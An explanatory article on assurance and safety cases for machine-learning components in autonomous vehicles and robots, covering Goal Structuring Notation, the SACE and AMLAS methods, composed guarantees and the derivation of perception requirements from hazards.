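# Assurance cases for machine learning in autonomous systems

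## What is an assurance case, and why does machine learning strain it?

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. An assurance case for acceptable safety is usually called a safety case. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades. Makers of driverless cars, aircraft and mobile robots now need them for systems with learned components, such as a camera-based pedestrian detector. A learned component's behaviour comes from training on data or experience, not from instructions that a programmer wrote. The established ways of arguing that software is safe rely heavily on such instructions.

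The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an assurance case as a "reasoned and compelling argument", supported by evidence, that a system will work as intended for a specified use in a specified setting. Evidence that a car brakes safely on dry town roads in daylight therefore does not show that it will do so on a motorway at night. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, use the definition in the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, which also requires the assumptions to be explicit and the case to be auditable.

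Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, divides an assurance case into a claim, the evidence, and an argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. The argument is the new part, because conventional standards list the evidence a developer must produce without stating why the committee that drew up the list thought it would suffice.

### Why regulators asked for safety cases

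Early safety law prescribed particular remedies. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in England and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Parliament then required at least two outlets for every seam. Such rules guard well against a repeat of the last accident but poorly against a new kind, which becomes a problem once each system differs a lot from the one before it. In 1972 a British government committee under Lord Robens proposed that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals and leave the method open. A company regulated this way uses a safety case to show that it has met the goals.

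*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces what led each British industry to adopt safety cases. The Windscale reactor fire of 1957 led to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, revised in 1965, which introduced licences and safety cases. On the railways, the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham crash of 1988 prompted public inquiries. Privatisation also mattered, because the safety case regulations of 1994 arrived as one national railway was being split into many companies whose operations had to be safe together. The Ministry of Defence made safety cases part of buying equipment in 1996. In aviation, EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, treats the safety case as a route to regulatory approval for a service or project, while developers of airborne software mostly follow DO-178C, a guideline with no explicit safety argument.

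Software caused problems for safety cases before machine learning did. In the late 1970s, Britain was considering an American reactor design that relied on computers for more of its functions, including the safety-critical shutdown system. Rushby recounts that the engineers had no good way to fit computers into a safety case that was essentially a narrative about the design, so they demanded an explicit argument connecting the evidence to the goals.

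On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless vehicle systems. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) describes the regulation as built around a safety-case approach. Manufacturers must also have audited safety governance, continuous monitoring and data recording, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026).

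### A braking argument in Goal Structuring Notation

Safety arguments written as ordinary prose were hard to review. Researchers who studied industrial cases in the 1990s found they had to annotate and cross-reference the documents to find the argument. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, presents the argument as a diagram instead.

Some cars brake by themselves when a pedestrian steps into their path. The operational design domain (ODD) of such a car is the set of road, speed, weather and light conditions in which its makers designed it to operate. A hazard is a system state or behaviour that can lead to harm. A very small safety argument for this car might have the following elements.

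| Element | Symbol | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal G1 | Rectangle | The braking function is acceptably safe within its ODD |
| Context C1 | Rounded box | ODD: town roads, up to 50 km/h, daylight, no snow |
| Strategy S1 | Parallelogram | Argument over all identified hazards |
| Context C2 | Rounded box | Hazard list |
| Assumption A1 | Oval marked "A" | Owners keep brakes and tyres in working order |
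| Goal G2 | Rectangle | The risk of failing to brake for a pedestrian is acceptably low |
| Goal G3 | Rectangle | The risk of braking hard for no reason is acceptably low |
| Solution Sn1 | Circle | Report of track tests with pedestrian dummies |
| Solution Sn2 | Circle | Record of false alarms in road trials |
| Assurance claim point ACP1 | Black square on the link from S1 to C2 | Pointer to a separate argument that the hazard list is complete |

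Solid-headed arrows run down from G1 through S1 to G2 and G3, and from those goals to their evidence, which GSN calls a solution. Hollow-headed arrows attach the contexts and the assumption. The arrows must not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself.

In Rushby's account each step has the logical form

(p₁ AND p₂ AND … AND pₙ) IMPLIES c.

Here p₁ and p₂ are G2 and G3, and c is G1. If either premise is false, G1 loses its support. In practice, even true premises only make G1 strongly credible, because there may be a danger that nobody thought of. Logicians call such a step inductive, whereas in a deductive step the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Rushby would like to make every step above the evidence deductive, so that all the doubt is confined to the evidence, though he concedes that this may not be feasible.

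The assumption and the assurance claim point are easy to confuse. The case deliberately gives no support for A1, so if owners let their tyres go bald, the argument stops applying to their cars. ACP1 indicates that a separate argument provides the support. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* (Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, 2024) explains assurance claim points with the same example of an argument over every hazard on a list, which is only as good as the list. For the car, the separate argument might cover who did the hazard analysis, which accident records they consulted, and whether a second team working independently found any new hazards. The idea comes from *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues), which separated the argument that a system is safe from the argument for trusting that safety argument. People had been mixing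 the two, which made both hard to follow.

Engineers could reuse much of the diagram for another vehicle. Replacing "failing to brake for a pedestrian" with a blank, written {hazard}, and repeating the branch once per hazard turns the argument into an argument pattern. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces the idea to design patterns in software engineering and ultimately to the architect Christopher Alexander. A pattern saves work and spreads good practice, but an engineer can fill in every blank of a pattern that does not suit the system. The Safety-Critical Systems Club therefore wants each pattern to come with a statement of when it applies and what work remains after using it. The Club also makes clear that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

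### Residual risk and verification

G1 contains the phrase "acceptably safe" because no engineer can reduce every risk to zero. Adler and Klaes describe the order in which designers reduce risk under the machinery standard ISO 12100. Designers first remove hazards or limit them by design, for example by fitting a weaker motor. They then add protective mechanisms, such as a light barrier that triggers a shutdown. Last, they warn the user about whatever is left. Somebody has to judge whether the residual risk, which remains after all these measures, is tolerable. In British practice, an operator must keep reducing risk until the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This test goes back to a 1949 court case involving the National Coal Board.

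Verification means checking that something meets its stated requirements, while validation means checking that the requirements were right. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) explain in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* how ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, distinguishes the two. Developers verify the vehicle by testing it in hazardous scenarios they already know, and validate it by searching for unknown ones, which they add to the known scenarios. If the estimated chance of meeting further unknown hazardous scenarios is too high, they have to change the function.

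### How engineers assure conventional software

Suppose engineers write the braking rule by hand. A system requirement might be to apply full braking if the time to collision with a pedestrian falls below 1.5 seconds. The engineers refine this into software requirements, then a design, then code, and record the links between the levels. A reviewer can trace the requirement to the comparison in the code and to tests on either side of the threshold, at 1.4 and 1.6 seconds. The reviewer can also pick any line of code and trace it back to the requirement it serves.

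DO-178C formalizes this for aircraft, with 71 objectives for the most critical software. One group covers the step from system requirements to software requirements. In Rushby's reconstruction, the unstated argument behind that group is that everything in the system requirements must appear correctly in the software requirements, and nothing may appear there without a reason. Rushby wrote in 2015 that faulty software was not known to have caused any serious airplane incident, though faulty requirements had caused some. Tracing reliably gets a requirement into the software intact, but it helps much less if the requirement is wrong.

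Tests do not cover everything in a hand-written program either, since even one of moderate size has more paths than anyone can run. But the code gives reviewers a reason to generalise from the tests, because they can see that the program takes the same branch at 1.6, 3 and 10 seconds.

### What changes when the component is trained

Nobody can write a rule for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, because "pedestrian" has no usable definition in terms of pixel values. This is why developers use machine learning for this task.

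In supervised learning, developers collect a training set of n examples, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an input such as an image and each y is the correct answer, usually a label that a person has added. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes training as a search for a function h that approximates f, the unknown function that produced the answers. Training adjusts the model's parameters, called weights in a neural network, to reduce a loss, which measures how far h is from f. The aim is for h to work on inputs outside the training set too.

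Reinforcement learning needs no labelled answers. The program acts, often in a simulator, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to increase its expected total reward over time. A braking controller rewarded for avoiding collisions and for a smooth ride will settle on a trade-off between them that no engineer wrote down.

In supervised learning, the data set takes the place of the specification. A reviewer can notice that a requirements document never mentions people in wheelchairs, but it is far harder to notice that they are missing from a million images. Because f is unknown, developers can compare h with f only at the examples they have.

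Machine learning also breaks the trace from requirement to code. A trained detector contains ordinary code, but that code mostly multiplies and adds, and with other weights it could detect tumours in X-rays. The weights determine the behaviour, and no particular weight corresponds to "detect a child beside a parked van". A reviewer can trace that requirement only as far as the network as a whole.

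Adler and Klaes show why existing standards are hard to apply to machine learning. IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety, contains tables of measures for each step of software development, with stricter measures for higher-risk functions. Training a network involves different steps, so the tables do not fit. Replacement tables are hard to write because the new measures should be as effective as the old ones, and nobody ever stated how effective the old ones were. The standard's numerical failure targets apply only to random hardware faults, and software faults count as systematic.

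The size of the input space also makes an assurance case harder to build. A single high-definition frame has 1920 × 1080 × 3 = 6,220,800 values, each with 256 brightness levels, so the number of possible frames has about fifteen million digits. Almost all of those frames are noise that no camera will record, but the realistic ones are still too many to list, and no one can define exactly which frames are realistic. Other software can also have a large input space, but a learned model lacks the visible branches that let a reviewer reason from a tested input to an untested one.

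The gap matters more because similar inputs can produce very different outputs. For example, a detector might score an image by multiplying each of its 6,220,800 values, which range from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001 and adding the results. If every value shifts up or down at random by 1/255, a single brightness level, the effects nearly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.01. But if each shift has the same sign as its weight, the effects add up and the score rises by about 24. Real networks are not linear, but many consist of linear pieces, within which small changes can add up in the same way. So a network can pass any number of tests with random noise and still give a different answer after a change that no human would notice.

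Weights and inputs play the same role in a neural network's weighted sums, so small changes to many weights can change its answer, just as small changes to many inputs can. Retraining usually changes most of the weights at once, so engineers can't trace the change to a short list of tests to repeat, as they can after editing one line of conventional code.

A system that uses machine learning can be hazardous even when nothing in it is broken. Borg and colleagues separate hazards caused by malfunctions, which the car standard ISO 26262 covers, from hazards caused by an intended function that isn't good enough, which ISO 21448 covers. A loose camera cable is a malfunction, but if a working camera and a correctly installed network miss a pedestrian in an unusual coat, that is a functional insufficiency. Learned components mostly add hazards of this second kind.

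### The evidence that a case combines

A high score on a set of test images is weak evidence of safety on its own, though it is the most natural evidence to offer for a network. Paterson and colleagues describe how a road-sign detector can fail. It may miss a stop sign, so the car enters a junction at speed. It may read a stop sign correctly but put it in the wrong place, so the car stops on a motorway because of a sign meant for the exit lane. It may confuse 30 mph with 60. Each failure could count as one error in an accuracy figure, but the harm depends on the road and on what the rest of the vehicle does next.

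Cases for learned components therefore draw on several kinds of evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into seven families: empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal, model-based, and operational or field data. The paper is mainly about generative AI, but the families also fit the braking car fairly well. Test results are empirical. An analysis of which parts of the image drive a detection is mechanistic, and a comparison with an earlier braking system is comparative. Specialists' judgement of whether the hazard list is complete is expert-driven. A mathematical proof that the output stays the same for every small change to a given image would be formal. A simulator provides model-based evidence about situations too dangerous to stage, and cars in service provide field data.

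A case also needs evidence about how the component was developed. The open safety case that Borg and colleagues published for SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system that runs in a simulator, follows AMLAS, a method from York, and calls for 34 items of evidence. They cover the derivation of requirements from hazards, the quality of the data, the training process, tests on verification data that had no influence on training, and tests of the detector inside the complete braking system. The safety case is large even though SMIRK's operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately minimal. SMIRK also has a runtime monitor that watches for out-of-distribution inputs (those unlike the training data). Tests of the complete system are necessary because many safety violations arise only when the detector's output feeds the brakes of a moving car, so tests on still images cannot reveal them.

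## How is a whole autonomous system argued to be safe?

A safety case has to start with the whole vehicle and work down to components such as the pedestrian detector. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method for doing this. SACE has eight stages, and each ends with a GSN argument pattern for developers to fill in. It runs alongside an ordinary system safety process and covers what autonomy changes. With conventional machines, engineers often rely on a human operator to handle unusual situations. Without that operator, they have to analyse the machine's surroundings much more explicitly.

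The University of York published the first issue in July 2022 and version 1.1 in July 2026. The new version mainly revises the last stage, on verification.

### The top-level argument

In outline, and with SACE's own labels, the argument runs as follows:

- G0: The system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life.
  - G1: It is sufficiently safe inside its defined operating context.
    - G3: The developers have sufficiently mitigated every hazardous scenario.
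      - G4: The system satisfies its safe operating concept, a specification of safe behaviour.
        - G5 (once per safety requirement): The design at this tier addresses the requirement.
          - G8: Evidence at this tier shows that the system satisfies it.
          - G9: The design at the next tier addresses it.
        - G6: The developers have acceptably managed the hazardous failures that the design could introduce.
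  - G7: The system remains sufficiently safe outside its operating context.

A tier is one level of detail in the design. The whole vehicle is the top tier, its sensing and control subsystems are the next, and individual cameras and networks come below those. Each requirement needs G8, G9 or both. G9 applies the same set of claims to the next tier down, and this repeats until the design reaches components that need no further breakdown.

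Because of G7, developers need an argument about what the vehicle does when snow starts to fall, even if they never meant it to drive in snow.

| Stage | Main outputs | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Operational domain model, autonomous capabilities, operating scenarios | The context correctly defines the scope of safe operation |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Decision analysis, list of hazardous scenarios | The list is complete and correct |
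| 3. Safe operating concept | System-level safety requirements, reduced operating domains | Meeting the concept mitigates every scenario on the list |
| 4. Safety requirements | Requirements for each tier | They keep the intent of the tier above |
| 5. Design | Design for each tier, log of decisions, review | The design can meet the requirements |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Safety analysis, mitigations | G6 |
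| 7. Operation outside the context | Boundary and transition assessments, minimum risk strategy | G7 |
| 8. Verification | Strategy, plan, log, results | G8 |

The patterns for stages 1 to 5 attach to the main argument at assurance claim points, as the separate argument about the hazard list did in the braking example.

### A delivery robot inside its operating context

For example, a company might build a robot to carry groceries along pavements and across residential streets. In **Stage 1**, the company states what the robot does by itself. The robot travels and crosses roads, but shop staff load it. The company then writes an operational domain model (ODM), which defines the conditions in which it will show the robot to be safe. For cars, the operational design domain (ODD) serves this purpose. The robot's ODM covers streets where traffic moves at up to 30 km/h, in daylight and without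 snow. It also lists what the robot may encounter there, including things unrelated to deliveries, such as dogs.

An ODM with too little detail can miss hazards. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose ODM mentions walls but not their material, although a laser sensor may fail to detect a translucent wall. An ODM for our street robot should list children separately from adults, because a parked car can hide a child completely.

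The company also describes operating scenarios, such as the robot waiting at the kerb while a car approaches. Nobody can list every scenario on a city street, and the company doesn't analyse or mitigate the ones it misses. Expert reviews, simulations and records from robots in service can each reveal some of the missing scenarios.

**Stage 2** breaks each scenario into steps and looks for the points where the robot makes a decision. For each one, the company compares the real state of the world with the robot's internal estimate of it, and works out what each option would lead to. At the kerb, the analysis might look like this:

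| Car approaching? | Robot's estimate | Robot starts to cross | Robot waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Car | Possible collision | Safe |
| Yes | No car | Possible collision | Safe, by luck |
| No | Car | Safe, by luck | May obstruct the pavement |
| No | No car | Safe | May obstruct the pavement |

Both possible collisions lead to the same entry in the list of hazardous scenarios, in which the robot starts to cross from the kerb while a car is approaching. The entry leaves out the robot's estimate because a wrong estimate is only one possible cause. In the first row, perception works but the planner makes a mistake, and testing only the car detector would not reveal it. The company repeats the analysis for the middle of the road, where waiting is no longer safe.

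In **Stage 3** the company writes the safe operating concept, which contains its definition of "sufficiently safe" and requirements on the behaviour of the whole robot. One requirement might be "While the robot is at the kerb, if a vehicle could reach the crossing within 6 seconds, the robot shall stay on the pavement." The road is 6 metres wide and the robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, so it needs 4 seconds to cross, plus 2 for its own length and a margin. A car at 30 km/h covers 50 metres in 6 seconds, so the robot must detect cars at least 50 metres away. This assumes that drivers keep to 30 km/h, an assumption the company has to check and record in the safety case.

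The concept may also include reduced operating domains, which are narrower conditions that apply, for example, after a failure. If the long-range radar fails, the robot could stay on one side of the road. The company could instead keep the domain unchanged and reduce the robot's capability by requiring a remote operator to approve each crossing.

In **Stage 4**, developers pass the requirements down the tiers. Perception has to report every vehicle within 50 metres, the planner has to keep the robot at the kerb when perception reports one, and the motors have to maintain 1.5 metres per second. The meaning of a requirement can change on the way down. If the top-tier requirement covers all vehicles but the one for the camera network lists only cars, buses and lorries, nobody has required the network to detect bicycles. The company's records may still link the two requirements, so developers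 have to explain why the lower requirements are enough as well as record the link. AMLAS, York's companion method, applies once a requirement reaches a learned component.

In **Stage 5**, the company designs each tier and justifies its main decisions. It considers robustness against unforeseen surroundings, tolerance of foreseen internal faults, and runtime monitors. For example, it might combine a camera with a radar, because two identical cameras would both fail in the same fog. Someone independent of the design work reviews the result.

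A design can meet all its requirements and still do something dangerous that none of them covers. In **Stage 6**, engineers search for such failures by applying a list of guidewords to each component, a technique called HAZOP. "Part of" might lead them to ask what happens if the robot detects the cab of a lorry but not its trailer. "Intermittent" might lead them to ask what happens if the robot detects a car only in every other frame and so never gets a good estimate of its speed. Once the engineers have chosen hardware, they also consider its known weaknesses, such as a camera that works poorly in low, bright sun. If they change the design to fix a failure, they repeat the analysis in case the fix has introduced another.

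### At the edge of the domain

**Stage 7** deals with the robot leaving its ODM. Suppose it starts to snow during a delivery. The robot has no snow sensor, so the company needs a proxy. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that uses the threshold for its fast wiper setting to recognise rain too heavy for autonomous driving, which works because the wipers speed up before the rain reaches the real limit. The robot could treat any rain or snow below 3 °C as snow. It would then sometimes stop in cold rain, and the company would lose some deliveries, but this wouldn't make the robot less safe. When the temperature hovers around 3 °C, the robot might switch repeatedly between "inside" and "outside", so the company could make it stay "outside" for at least ten minutes each time.

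The company has to show that the robot recognises the boundary of the ODM when approaching and crossing it in either direction. The company considers cases where the robot recognises the boundary too early or too late, misses it, or detects one that isn't there. It also models four states, based on whether the robot is inside or outside the ODM and whether it is driving itself. Some of the twelve possible transitions between these states should never happen, such as the robot starting to drive itself while outside the ODM.

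Finally, the company chooses a minimum risk strategy for operation outside the ODM. On the pavement, the robot moves to the side, stops and calls an operator. If it is already in the road, it first continues to the nearer kerb, because stopping in front of traffic could be the most dangerous option. Handing over to a remote operator would take too long. The robot crosses the road in 4 seconds, while Hawkins and colleagues report that human drivers have taken around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking over from an autonomous car.

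This part of the argument has two weaknesses. The company can analyse only those conditions outside the ODM that somebody has imagined. The robot may also fail to recognise the boundary for the same reason that it fails to detect cars. For example, snow on the lens could hide both the snowfall and the traffic, which would be a common-cause failure (one cause disabling several functions). The temperature proxy helps with the second weakness because it does not depend on the camera.

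Researchers do not all use the ODM in the same way. *Insights from Railway Professionals* (2025) applies it to a hypothetical driverless version of the Berlin S-Bahn because the ODM is not tied to one type of system. However, the paper describes the ODM as suited to systems that cannot exist outside the modelled area. Even though a train cannot leave its tracks, snow could still create conditions outside the model, so a railway also needs something like Stage 7.

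### Verification and the 2026 changes

**Stage 8** supplies evidence at every tier. The company might test the camera network on recorded images, the planner in simulation, and the complete robot on a closed road with a dummy car. It has to show that the tests cover every safety requirement, the features of the ODM and their combinations, the operating scenarios, and rare but dangerous situations. A formal proof covers every case in a mathematical model, but the model may differ from the real robot, so Hawkins and colleagues recommend combining proofs with tests.

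In the 2022 issue, a single verification log contained the planned activities and the reasons for them. Version 1.1 moves these into a separate verification plan. The log now records what the team did, who did it and when, and what went wrong, so a reviewer can compare the work with the plan. The argument pattern also has new claims that the team carried out its tests and proofs in a trustworthy way, since passed tests are poor evidence if the team reran the failures until they passed.

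### What SACE leaves out

SACE takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as an input. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of defining it with a British Law Commission consultation on driverless cars. The consultation offered three standards, none of which won a majority: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, or safer than the average driver.

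G0 covers the system's entire operational life, yet every SACE activity takes place before deployment. If traffic on the robot's streets speeds up a year later, the 50-metre calculation no longer holds, and no SACE activity would detect the change. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats evidence of continued safe operation as a necessary part of the safety case, so developers have to get that evidence from outside SACE.

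The method also covers only one system at a time. It treats other robots as part of the surroundings and gives no specific guidance on groups that cooperate. Two delivery robots, for example, might each wait for the other at a dropped kerb while one is still in the road.

There is little published evidence of how well SACE works, and version 1.1 still describes fuller case studies as planned. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2024) adapts the method to driverless light rail in Berlin. The seven-step version, SACRED, adds interviews with train drivers and reviews of past incidents, and produces the safe operating concept at the end. The railway system was still hypothetical, so the work doesn't show that the resulting argument would be valid in service, though it does show that other engineers find SACE's ideas useful.

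### Why safe components do not add up to a safe system

Suppose the company proves that the robot's planner never starts a crossing while its map shows an approaching vehicle. If the perception network misses a cyclist, the map shows an empty road and the robot sets off, even though the proof is correct. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with a pedestrian missing from a scene graph, a structured description of objects and their relations. Information can also get lost between components. If the network's output means "probably no car" but the interface passes on only "no car", the planner treats the absence of a car as certain.

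Engineers can make such dependencies explicit with assume–guarantee contracts. A contract specifies the properties a component's output will have if certain assumptions hold. The planner's contract might assume that reported distances are accurate to within 2 metres, so somebody has to show that perception guarantees this. If perception guarantees that accuracy only in daylight, the combined argument is limited to daylight too.

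Guarantees also weaken as they combine. If one component meets its contract with probability at least p₁ and another with probability at least p₂, then both do so with probability at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1.

Two components at 99% give 98%, and ten give only 90%. This rule holds even if the failures are not independent.

In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) present a tool they built that uses this rule to combine proofs, tests and assumptions into an assurance case. In their braking example, a car measures the distance to the vehicle ahead with a radar, a laser sensor and a learned camera system, and uses the median of the three readings. They assume that the manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser sensor's accuracy if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median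 is accurate whatever the camera reports. This argument covers 35% of the simulated situations without any tests of perception, so the tool can use its testing time for the other 65%.

After eight hours of simulation, the tool could guarantee with 99.8% confidence that the car kept its distance with probability at least 94.59%. Testing the whole system for the same time gave a lower bound of 91.55% at the same confidence. In a second example, with a drone flying along a wall in wind, the figures were 99.81% and 99.61%.

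The improvement depends on the assumed sensor guarantees, so the result would be wrong if the radar were worse than its maker promised. The simulated camera system also outputs the true distance plus a little random noise, so the example gives no evidence about how a real network fails. Even the better figure for the car allows for failure in more than 5% of cases. The example gives good support to the method of combining evidence, but it is far from a safety case for a real car.

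A real perception network usually has no specification to put into a contract. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a workaround called a perception contract. Engineers use data to estimate the range of outputs the network might produce in each situation, and prove that the system stays safe for every output in that range. For a car 50 metres away, the range might be 44 to 57 metres. Researchers have built such contracts for lane keeping and automated landing. The proof applies to the real network only while its outputs stay within the range, which they may not in situations unlike the data.

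There is no general method yet for combining all this evidence. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists machine-checkable contracts for components, including learned ones, among the research still needed. Zheng and colleagues also consider the problem open. They oppose merging proofs, test statistics and field records into a single confidence score, because each kind of evidence has different strengths and limits.

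They recommend limiting how much the system's safety depends on its learned components. In the Simplex architecture, a runtime monitor checks a learned controller and switches to a simpler, verified controller when a safety condition fails. But the monitor also needs reliable information. If it uses the same map as the planner, the cyclist will be missing from its data too, and it will not switch controllers.

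## How does a hazard become a number that a network must meet?

A planner and a runtime monitor can both fail when perception misses a pedestrian, so a safety case has to specify how good perception must be. The people training the network need an ML safety requirement, which is a measurable demand on a learned component, derived from a system hazard. An instruction such as "do not hit pedestrians" does not help them. To derive the requirement, developers decide how often the hazard may cause harm, work out the acceptable probability of system failure in a single encounter, convert that into a demand on perception, and choose a measurement of the network's output that shows whether it meets the demand.

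*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a "semantic gap" between what people intend a component to do and what its written requirements demand. A network's developers have to define "notice the pedestrian in time" before the car reaches the road, which nobody had to do for a human driver.

### A worked example

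Suppose the hazard is that a car fails to brake for a pedestrian in its path. Its makers decide to tolerate one resulting collision per 100 million km. They estimate that the car has to brake for a pedestrian once every 1,000 km, or 100,000 times in 100 million km. The car may therefore fail in at most one encounter in 100,000, a probability of 10⁻⁵.

The car takes 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². Its stopping distance is

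20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 6) ≈ 43 m.

If the detector has a range of 60 m, the car covers about 17 m between the point where it could first detect the pedestrian and the point where it must react. That takes 0.83 s, enough for 8 frames at 10 frames a second. Let p be the probability that the network misses the pedestrian in one frame. If misses are independent, the network misses all 8 frames with probability p⁸, and the requirement p⁸ ≤ 10⁻⁵ gives p ≤ 0.24. A network that misses 10% of frames would meet this limit easily, because it would miss all 8 with probability 10⁻⁸.

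The calculation is simple, but people have to choose nearly all the numbers in it. To set the tolerable rate, Hawkins and colleagues suggest comparing the system with an existing one, using existing standards, or asking domain experts and users. BMW Group and its industry partners aim for a "positive risk balance" against average human driving. Paterson and colleagues suggest a stricter comparison, with a careful and competent driver, because the average includes drunk and tired drivers. The makers must also divide the tolerable rate among causes. In the example, all of it goes to perception, which leaves nothing for worn brakes or planning errors.

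Small changes to the other choices can matter just as much:

| Changed assumption | Effect, with independent misses in 10% of frames |
|---|---|
| Wet road, braking at 4 m/s² | Stopping distance is 60 m, so no frames are left |
| Pedestrian appears from behind a van 50 m away | 3 frames are left, and the network misses all of them with probability 10⁻³ |
| Car brakes only after three detections, to avoid false alarms | Probability of failure rises from 10⁻⁸ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, above the limit |
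| Encounters occur every 100 km, not every 1,000 km | Tolerable failure probability per encounter falls to 10⁻⁶ |

### When misses persist from frame to frame

The assumption of independence matters more than any of these. If the network misses a pedestrian because of random noise in the camera, it may detect her in the next frame, where the noise is different. But if it misses her because she is wearing a costume unlike anything in the training data, the next frame shows the same costume. In the extreme case, a miss in the first frame means a miss in all 8. The probability of missing her altogether is then 10%, which is ten million times higher than if the misses were independent, even though the per-frame miss rate is the same.

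Real networks fall somewhere in between. If 10% of frames are misses and each miss has an 80% chance of leading to another, the probability of 8 in a row is 0.1 × 0.8⁷, or about 2%. Consistently missing a small group of pedestrians can be just as dangerous. Suppose the network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in every frame, and misses each of the others in 10% of frames, independently. Its overall miss rate is 10.09%, which hardly anyone reading a test report would distinguish from 10%. Yet it fails in one encounter in 1,000, which is a hundred times the tolerable rate.

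A tolerable probability of 10⁻⁵ for missing all 8 frames in an encounter allows the network to miss 24% of frames if misses are independent, but only 0.001% if a miss in one frame always means a miss in all 8. A per-frame rate is therefore an inadequate requirement unless the developers also show how misses cluster. They could instead require that the network miss all 8 frames in at most one encounter in 100,000. This needs far more test data, because the frames from one encounter count as a single trial.

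### The missing link between crashes and frames

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found that published safety cases had claims about vehicles at the top and claims about networks at the bottom, with little to connect them. They point to a template with two sample claims, that a vehicle has no more than 89 crashes per million miles and that a network identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template does not explain how the network's detection rate affects the vehicle's crash rate.

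Their own template supplies the connection. For each situation in which a mistake by the car would cause a crash, it multiplies three probabilities:

P(situation) × P(harmful misses, given the situation) × P(crash, given both).

A "harmful miss" is a sequence of perception errors long enough to cause the dangerous behaviour. Developers add up the results for all the situations and include an allowance for crashes that fit none of them. They also subdivide each situation by conditions that affect only perception, such as crowding or rain. Every step of the argument above the test results is deductive, as Rushby recommended.

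Salay and colleagues tried this on PointPillars, a network that detects objects from laser measurements, with public recordings from Karlsruhe. In their example, the car approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. They used physics and simulation to show that losing 0.48 s of braking at the worst moment is enough to cause a crash, which is 5 frames at 10 frames a second. The car's tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, drops an object only after 9 consecutive misses, so a crash requires at least 14 missed frames in an approach that lasts at most 55.

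| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound after allowing for sampling error | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

The bound, weighted by how often each kind of scene occurs, is about 10⁻⁴ per approach. Crowded scenes contribute nearly 90% of it, although the network did slightly better in them, because there were only 67 crowded frames and the allowance for sampling error was therefore large. So the calculation mostly shows that the developers need more data on crowded scenes.

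Salay and colleagues also assume that junctions are 500 m apart and that the car meets a stopped vehicle at each one. At 10⁻⁴ per approach, that allows one crash every 5,000 km, which is far too often. This estimate is partly pessimistic by design, since they also assume that every sequence with 14 or more misses ends in a crash. But the assumption that misses are independent is optimistic. They accept it for typical vehicles but expect it to fail for unusual ones, where one miss probably means that the network will miss every later frame too. If one stopped vehicle in 1,000 is unusual in this way, the bound becomes more than ten times worse.

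They propose judging whether errors are independent by their cause. Rain may disturb each measurement independently, whereas a car whose surface reflects badly does so in every frame. Developers would then use a different formula for each condition. The case study does not do this, so it demonstrates the method better than the detector's safety.

### Requirements for a pedestrian crossing

In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) start from the requirement that a car shall stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. They derive three requirements for the car's detector. It must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing from 50 m away, detect each one in at least 4 of every 5 frames, and place each within 50 cm of their true position.

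The paper gives a reason for each number, but some reasons are stronger than others. The 50 m is meant to let a car stop comfortably from 60 km/h while losing about 20 km/h every second. Braking at that rate takes 3 seconds and 25 m. The other 25 m is 1.5 seconds of travel at full speed, which could cover reaction time and a slippery road, but the paper does not explain it. A reviewer therefore cannot tell how much margin would remain if the system became slower.

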